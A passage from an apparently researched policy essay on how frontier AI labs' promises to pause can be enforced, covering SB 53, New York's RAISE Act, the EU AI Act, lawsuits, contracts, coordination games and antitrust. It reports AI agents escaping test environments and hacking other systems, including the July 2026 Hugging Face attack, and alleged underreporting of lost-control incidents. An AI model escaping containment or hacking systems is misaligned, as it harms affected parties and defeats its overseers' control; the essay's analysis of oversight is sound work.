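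SB 53's ban on misleading statements is broader. It covers anything materially untrue or misleading that a developer says about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models or its efforts to manage that risk. A lab that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could break this rule. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable when made, which would protect most sincere promises that a lab later withdrew.

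The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The watchdog thought the framework required the safeguards for any model that OpenAI rated high-risk for hacking, while OpenAI thought it required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. California does not appear to have fined OpenAI over this. A company that drafts its own rules has an advantage in such a dispute, and may have a reason to write the next version more loosely.

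There is a reasonable case for letting companies write the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. It describes SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, because companies with the expertise design their own practices and government gathers evidence for later laws. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, has since joined Anthropic. The paper does not present SB 53 as the final law on the subject, and a law meant to produce evidence is a weak way to make a company stop.

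### New York and the ban it repealed

New York nearly had a rule against risky deployments that labs could not have removed themselves. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the ban before it took effect.

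The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet used it against a lab. It copies almost word for word California's duty to publish and follow a framework, and it has the same 30-day deadline for publishing changes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act expressly creates no private right to sue.

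New York went further than California in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules and require extra reports. The office might try to make labs give notice before they weaken a policy, though a lab would object that legislators had already set the deadline for notice at 30 days after the change.

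The amended act also contains one outright prohibition. Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. A developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York can therefore enforce this filing requirement more directly than it can challenge a developer's judgement that a model is safe.

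Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Protection for staff who report a breach

An attorney general must learn that a lab has broken its framework before enforcing it, and that often depends on staff reporting it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

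SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees a safety test fail may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility in this way. Other staff still have some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers reports of legal violations and SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer to break its own framework. This improves on 2023, when a breach of the RSP was only a breach of company policy.

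However, replacing a framework with a weaker one is not a violation, so a safety researcher who learned that managers planned to delete a pause clause would have to rely on the protection for reporting a substantial danger. These provisions also do not cover telling a journalist. New York's final act contains no whistleblower protections, and legislators also dropped third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

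### A European duty the lab did not write

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty that a lab can't escape by editing its own policy. Under Article 55, a company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate that risk. This category covers models about as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that it includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

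A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first make the risks acceptable, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. This amounts to a promise to pause that no signatory can delete alone. A company can leave the code or refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

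Each lab writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them itself. A lab that wanted to avoid a pause could relax its criteria. It would have to send the revised framework to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days, and the Commission could then disagree with it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on such a disagreement. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For an intentional or negligent breach, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

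The Commission therefore comes closest to being an outside judge that can overrule a lab's decision to release a model. Its authority covers only the European market, so a lab could withdraw the model there and continue elsewhere. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the incidents that year in which AI agents escaped from tests.

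The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier lab under these powers yet. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over agents that had left test environments and hacked other systems. The outcome may show whether the Act covers what a lab does before release, when a pause in training would matter most.

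### Suing over misleading promises

Consumer-protection law is older and less specific. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public prosecutors can seek penalties under it, and anyone who has lost money or property because of such a practice can ask a court to stop it.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its Foundation under this law on 16 November 2026, after the July attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments when it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost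 control of agents more than 80 times, while publicly disclosing only 27 incidents.

A state could use the same theory against a lab that promised to pause, carried on, and told customers it was following its policy, although the suit itself is not about a promise to pause. The state would have to prove that the statements were likely to mislead people, but not that anyone had lost money.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, but courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh products. The state is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations and a court order changing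 its practices, which could matter more than the fines.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

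Getting evidence may be a bigger obstacle for the state. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively. If an attorney general with subpoena powers struggles to find out what happened during testing, a private claimant would probably do worse.

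Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 on ten counts, including deceptive practices and negligence. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users. Neither state's suit appears to have reached a judgment.

An open change of policy is harder to attack as deception. A promise is deceptive if the company doesn't mean it when making it, but a later change of mind doesn't make it a lie. One precedent does help people who relied on the old wording. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, brought a case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading programme Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information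 it had collected under the old one. The Commission treated applying the new policy to old data as an unfair practice. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting out the information.

The analogy works only in part. Gateway's customers had given the company something identifiable under the old promise, and the company could have kept applying that promise to them alone. A lab can't pause only for the people who relied on its pledge. Employees who took a job because of the pledge might argue that a court should enforce it because they reasonably relied on it. The lab would point out that its policy had always allowed the board to change it.

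### Claims based on the danger itself

California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. This claim does not depend on any promise, so if a court agreed, it could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whatever the company's policy allowed. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, which companies may not test without proper safeguards if the products can hurt people.

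California courts have extended nuisance law before. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and made them pay towards removing it. But that lead was already in people's houses, whereas a state that wanted to stop the training of a new model would have to persuade a judge to act on harm that might never happen.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, so they must show that they themselves lost money or property. The state's courts have sometimes accepted that a nonprofit meets this test if it had to divert resources to counter a harmful practice.

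The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the labs' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs are asking for much more than any lab has promised, and a judge may think a general halt is a matter for legislators. Labs that expect their admissions to be cited in court may also publish less candid risk reports.

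### Anthropic's new investors

Securities law, by contrast, pushes a listed company to disclose its risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued in Anthropic's public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Investors can sue over later statements under Rule 10b-5, made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, but they must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused their losses. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, can also enforce both Acts.

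Investors might have a good claim against a lab that told them it would hold back any model it couldn't make safe when it had already decided to drop that policy. But Anthropic told its investors that it might soon cross its threshold for automated AI research and that it might act against their financial interests. Disclosures like these make it harder to argue that the company hid the risks.

Investors can also recover only what they lose on their shares, and pausing is more likely to lower the share price than carrying on is. If a lab broke its promise and released a very profitable model, its investors would have no loss to claim unless something went wrong. After a disaster, they could argue that the lab's safety statements had been false. Fear of such a suit may make executives more careful about what they say, and perhaps about what they do. As of 5 December 2026, Anthropic had been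 listed for just over two weeks, so investors had had little time to test any of this.

### Suits against a public benefit corporation's directors

Stockholders can also sue the directors of a Delaware PBC for neglecting their duty to weigh other interests alongside profit. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, the claimants must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. A charity or a group of worried employees could easily own the roughly 24,100 shares needed at the offer price of $83. OpenAI is not listed, so its stockholders would need the full 2%, which was worth about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation.

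Winning would be much harder. Section 365 protects a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A board that read a Risk Report, heard the objections and then voted either to continue or to pause would probably be protected. The suit would be more useful against directors who had never considered the danger.

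People who own no shares can't bring this claim, and no stockholder appears to have brought one against an AI lab.

### If a lab deletes the clause first

Suppose a lab's published framework commits it to pause if a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon and the safeguards are not ready. On 1 March both conditions are met, and the lab pauses. On 10 March it deletes the clause and publicly explains that rivals already sell similar models and that stopping alone would achieve nothing. It releases the model on 20 March without having said anything false.

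| Legal route | What remains open |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing over the deleted clause, because the lab obeyed it until 10 March |
| Deception | Claims by people who gave something up because of the old promise, or over sales material that still repeats it |
| Public nuisance | A claim that the release itself endangers the public |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can find the risk too high and restrict the model in Europe |
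| Securities law | A claim only if the lab hid its plans from investors and they later lost money |
| Suit by PBC stockholders | A claim that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational |

The lab freed itself from its promise, without breaking it, after a nine-day pause. Anyone who still wants to stop the lab therefore has to prove danger, concealment or bad decision-making. The lab would risk a penalty under SB 53 if it cited its rivals' models as its reason while knowing that they had no such models. If it had left the promise in place and released the model anyway, California could have sought up to $1 million for the breach.

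The deleted clause could still be used as evidence that the lab had recently written that a model like this one should not go ahead without better safeguards. The Commission or a nuisance claimant could ask what had changed about the danger, rather than about the competition. A lab that foresaw this might prefer never to write a precise clause, which would leave outsiders with less to enforce or cite.

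### Three federal bills

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and none is law. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so someone other than the lab could decide that it must not go ahead. They would do so in different ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a model, but labs would have no fixed federal rule to meet beforehand.
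- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab released an advanced model. The lab would have to wait for a yes, whereas under most current law it can go ahead until someone stops it.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside labs and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That comes closest to a power to order a pause in development, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

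None of the three would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft from September would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House bill from July was aimed at emergencies, and in some of them the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*).

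### What a private contract could add

A lab could bind itself by contract without waiting for Congress to act. In exchange for a grant or cheaper financing, it could promise a named outsider not to train a model above a stated amount of computing power until an agreed evaluator had approved its safeguards. The lab couldn't change that promise without the other party's consent.

Courts are also more willing to order someone not to do something than to order them to cooperate. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court forbade the singer Johanna Wagner to perform at a rival theatre, but would not make her sing at the theatre that had hired her. By the same logic, if OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause were in a contract, a court could enforce the promise to stop more easily than the promise to assist.

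The lab could also put money at stake, for example by placing $5 billion with an independent agent who would pay it to a charity if the evaluator found a breach. The lab might later try to recover the money by arguing that the charity had lost nothing, since California courts can refuse to enforce damages that were unreasonable when the parties agreed on them. The parties could reduce this risk by defining the payment as a price for going ahead instead of a punishment for breach, though a court might still treat it as a punishment.

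Companies already borrow on terms like these. The Italian power company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a climate target. It missed its 2023 emissions target and had to pay the higher rate, which it couldn't cancel by announcing a new target. But on $20 billion of debt, a quarter of a point is $50 million a year, which would hardly influence a lab deciding whether to give up its place at the frontier.

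Ordinary insurance can't supply a large enough sum either. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be too big for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. But a bond only has to cost the lab more than the lab would gain by carrying on, so it doesn't have to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

No frontier lab appears to have put up a bond or given a named outsider the right to enforce a promise to pause. OpenAI came closest in two agreements, each with a party that had something the company needed. It can't end its agreement with California's Attorney General on its own, and its former contract with Microsoft provided for an outside panel.

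A rival lab might be the most motivated enforcer, since it would benefit from the pause and watch for breaches. But competition law may limit what rivals can agree to. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the companies already faced a suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

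## Does announcing conditions for stopping change what rivals do?

A promise to stop does much more good if it leads rivals to hold back too, since they can otherwise carry on after the lab stops. Whether it can do so depends on what a rival would gain by racing and how well each lab can see what the others are doing.

### A game between two labs

Suppose that labs A and B must each decide whether to hold back or race. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

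| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 or 5 |
| A races | A gets 3 or 5, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If racing alone is worth 3, this is an assurance game, in which each lab prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. Let p be the probability B assigns to A holding back. Holding back gives B an average of 4p. Racing gives it an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good for B when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p is at least two-thirds.

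If racing alone is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then gives B an average of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p it gets on average from holding back, whatever the value of p. B does better by racing even if it is certain that A will hold back, although both labs would prefer holding back together to racing together.

A promise by A to hold back can therefore work in the assurance game, if B finds it believable enough, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. There, A has to promise something else, namely to do whatever it sees B doing. Suppose that this promise is binding and that A misreads B's conduct with probability e. B's average payoffs are then:

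- Holding back: 4(1 − e) + 0 × e = 4 − 4e
- Racing: 2(1 − e) + 5e = 2 + 3e

B prefers to hold back if 4 − 4e is greater than 2 + 3e, which is true when A misreads B less than two times in seven (about 29%). If racing alone were worth 18 to B instead of 5, the limit would fall to one time in ten, so the more B stands to gain from racing alone, the more accurate A's verification has to be.

A can fail to notice that B is racing, or accuse B of racing when B is being careful. If A never makes a false accusation, B prefers to hold back even when A would miss a race more than half the time. But if A catches every race and also wrongly accuses a careful B more than half the time, B might as well race, because A will probably race whatever B does.

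Appendix A of Anthropic's policy could lead to this second mistake. It requires Anthropic to match careful rivals only if Anthropic has strong evidence of their care, so a careful rival that can't provide that evidence gets no delay in return. The high standard of proof protects Anthropic from being fooled, but it also weakens rivals' incentive to be careful.

Some conditions are much easier to check than others. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could not determine whether the pace of AI progress there had doubled, and a rival relying on public information would do worse. An evaluator could probably tell more reliably whether a lab was doing a very large training run, because that takes many chips and a lot of electricity.

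The game also assumes that A responds at once. If A discovers in March that B has been racing since January, B keeps its two months' lead.

### Pausing alone

A lab might pause alone in the hope of reassuring rivals who would also like to slow down, or of convincing them and their governments that the danger is real. In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing alone only gives the rival a lead. If both labs are racing and A stops, A's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and B's rises from 2 to 5.

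In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Felstead, a legal researcher, also discusses the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. He thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

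That explanation describes an assurance game in which p was too low. But labs in a prisoner's dilemma would also have ignored the letter, so its failure does not show which game they were in. Better assurances would help only if they were in an assurance game.

### Waiting for each other

According to Felstead, Anthropic also wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and it could verify that they had. Research on commitment games, in which players can bind themselves before they act, gives some support to such promises. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that players can overcome a prisoner's dilemma with commitments that depend on what the other player does, but not with unconditional ones.

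In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues proved more generally that if players can make their commitments depend on each other's commitments, they can support any outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as it could guarantee by itself. In the game above, those outcomes include both labs holding back and both labs racing, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that it will happen.

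If every lab adopted Anthropic's sentence, each could wait for the others to slow down first, and all of them could race indefinitely without breaking a promise. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) treats this circularity as one of the main problems with such commitments. A lab could avoid this by making a small first move on its own, or several labs could set a date on which they would all start slowing down.

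The theorem also requires players to reveal how their commitments work, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes as potentially impractical. Since Anthropic has not defined "clear" or "strong" evidence, a rival can't tell what it would have to do to make Anthropic delay.

More rivals make matching harder. Suppose A has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, and A benefits from holding back only if all five do. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, below the two-thirds that A needs even in the assurance game.

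Penalties can help more than matching does. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a short race in which developers may pledge to act safely and accept a penalty if they break the pledge. The pledges led to socially beneficial results in every scenario studied, provided that other developers or an institution imposed the penalties. The models therefore support enforceable pledges, which the labs have not made. A later overview of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), notes that developers in these models were always either safe or unsafe, so the models did not test promises that depend on a rival's conduct.

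### A prize for being close

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause would work differently. If OpenAI dropped out to help a careful leader, the race would have one fewer contender, and the leader could take more care with less risk of being overtaken. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which both effects appear.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's s is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h measures hostility between the teams.

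Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then chooses s = μ/(nh), or 1 if that is larger than 1. Here are some examples with μ = 2:

| Teams | Hostility (h) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

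Removing one team out of four, which is roughly what OpenAI's clause was meant to do, cuts the danger by a third. Halving the hostility between teams reduces the danger even more. A lab that truly shared a rival's values would not mind much if the rival won, so it would have less reason to cut corners.

Surprisingly, the race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know how far apart they are. A runner-up that knows exactly how far behind it is also knows how much safety it must give up to win, so the leader has to give up safety to stay ahead. The leader then chooses s equal to its lead divided by h, again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 2 and h = 1, this information raises the average chance of disaster from zero to about 42%.

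In the first game, better information made cooperation easier because Lab A needed to know whether B was holding back. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* instead learn how capable their rivals are, so the two results don't conflict. An evaluator working at several labs would ideally report whether each lab is holding back without revealing how capable it is. That is difficult for OpenAI's clause and for Anthropic's promise to delay when it is far ahead, because both depend on who is close to building the most advanced systems.

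In this simplified model, teams choose their safety level once and can't make promises, the winner takes everything, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so in reality danger can come before anyone has won. The model is more reliable on the direction of these effects than on their size.

A stop-and-assist promise also gives rivals a reason to try to qualify, because the lab that did would lose a major competitor and gain its help, which could include staff and computers. A rival might exaggerate its progress or its caution, or speed up to qualify first. No lab is known to have done this. OpenAI has been so vague about the clause that a rival would be unwise to plan on benefiting from it.

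### Did other labs follow Anthropic?

The labs' safety frameworks offer some evidence about whether one company's promise influences others. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a government summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

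Anthropic published its policy first, and later frameworks resembled it in tying stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities. But the companies also faced common pressure. The British government had asked leading labs to describe their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks in February 2025, the same month as the follow-up summit in Paris, which had been set as the deadline in Seoul. If they had been acting only on Anthropic's example, they would probably not have published so close together.

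Both explanations may be partly right, because Anthropic's policy showed governments what they could ask for. If so, the policy may have influenced Anthropic's rivals mainly through officials. The spread of frameworks shows only that companies copied the practice of publishing one. That is weak evidence that a rival would copy a pause, because writing a framework takes a large company very little effort.

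Companies also adopted similar exceptions based on what rivals do. Anthropic's October 2024 footnote let it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival passed a danger threshold first. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta's most serious risk category covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's earlier release could take a Meta model out of that category.

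If there are only two labs, A and B, such a clause in A's policy could deter B from racing recklessly, because B knows that A would then race too. It works less well among many labs, because one company that doesn't care what the others do can release a dangerous model, and every lab with such a clause may then loosen its own rules. OpenAI limited this danger by promising to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met those conditions.

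Amodei thinks Anthropic's example has been very influential. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few did, he says, those companies became much more interested in the practice. One lab could plausibly influence another this way, even if the rival doesn't care about safety. But the account comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who doesn't name the practice or the companies.

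Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may mention a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build more powerful AI faster. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. Judging Anthropic's overall influence would require comparing the safety practices it has spread with how much its competition has sped up AI development, and nobody has a good measure of either.

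### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that they were asking for the means to coordinate later, not for an immediate slowdown. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", but that description would fit either of the games above. The letter is good evidence that many of them wanted the option to hold back together, though their employers had not agreed to anything.

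On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic promised to admit whatever its rivals did. He called them the key to verifying any promise about pace. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, a step he said needed government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training.

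Three rivals replied within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported:

- Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, wrote "Dario is right" and gave no terms.
- Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law before it began.
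- Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

None of them accepted a speed limit, a trigger or a date. Their statements may have made each lab a little more confident that the others would cooperate. But a lab could carry on as before without contradicting the statements, so a rival had nothing to verify.

Amodei wrote that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. If the lead were six months, a joint American slowdown could delay development by at most six months. The whole plan therefore depends on what competitors do, and Chinese developers had not joined it.

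The most concrete result so far is that evaluators have started work at Anthropic and signed agreements with OpenAI. Rivals responded in this case to a move Anthropic made alone, although all of them were also under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face. Labs also give up much less by admitting evaluators than they would by slowing down.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including outside assessment and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start".

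Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, went further and proposed a law that would make labs wait before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

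Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. Two weeks is very little time to find and fix a serious flaw. But when every lab is waiting for another to act, a short delay is a useful first move because Anthropic risks little by going first, rivals can match it without giving up much, and the embedded evaluators could check that it happened. As of 5 December, it was too early to tell whether rivals would follow. If none matches the delay over the next few models, that will be evidence against the hope that restraint spreads by example.

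Amodei also wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than Anthropic's 2023 promise to sound the alarm in the worst case. The condition concerns the belief that justified founding the company, and it does not depend on what rivals do. But he did not specify what evidence would change the company's mind, and in the same passage he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so a rival is unlikely to base its plans on this promise.

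### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspected that the labs wanted rules that would protect them from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

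Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing was dangerous but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

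The critics are right that the labs' interests conflict. In the game, each lab's payoff was 4 if they held back together, but a slowdown that froze the current rankings might give the leader 5 and the runner-up only 1. The runner-up would get 2 from an open race, so it would refuse to cooperate however good the verification was. A rule that slowed only the most advanced models would be fairer, because other labs could catch up. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, similarly applies its strictest duties only to companies with large revenues.

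Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma may want a rule for everyone and still have good reason not to stop alone. A fishing company may likewise support quotas without leaving its own boats in port. A better test is whether the lab takes the steps it can reasonably take on its own. Anthropic has taken several since September, and they have slowed it somewhat. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the waiting period, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to be expensive.

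### What competition law allows

Even labs that trusted each other would have trouble agreeing to slow down, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most of them under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms, but treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example of the second group, and a joint pause could look very much like one.

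The legal risk depends on how the labs organise the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a lab whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop the relevant work and notify other developers. Those developers would then stop similar work until they had adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

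| How labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still restricts another's output |
| All sign a formal agreement to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| A law requires them to pause | Largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

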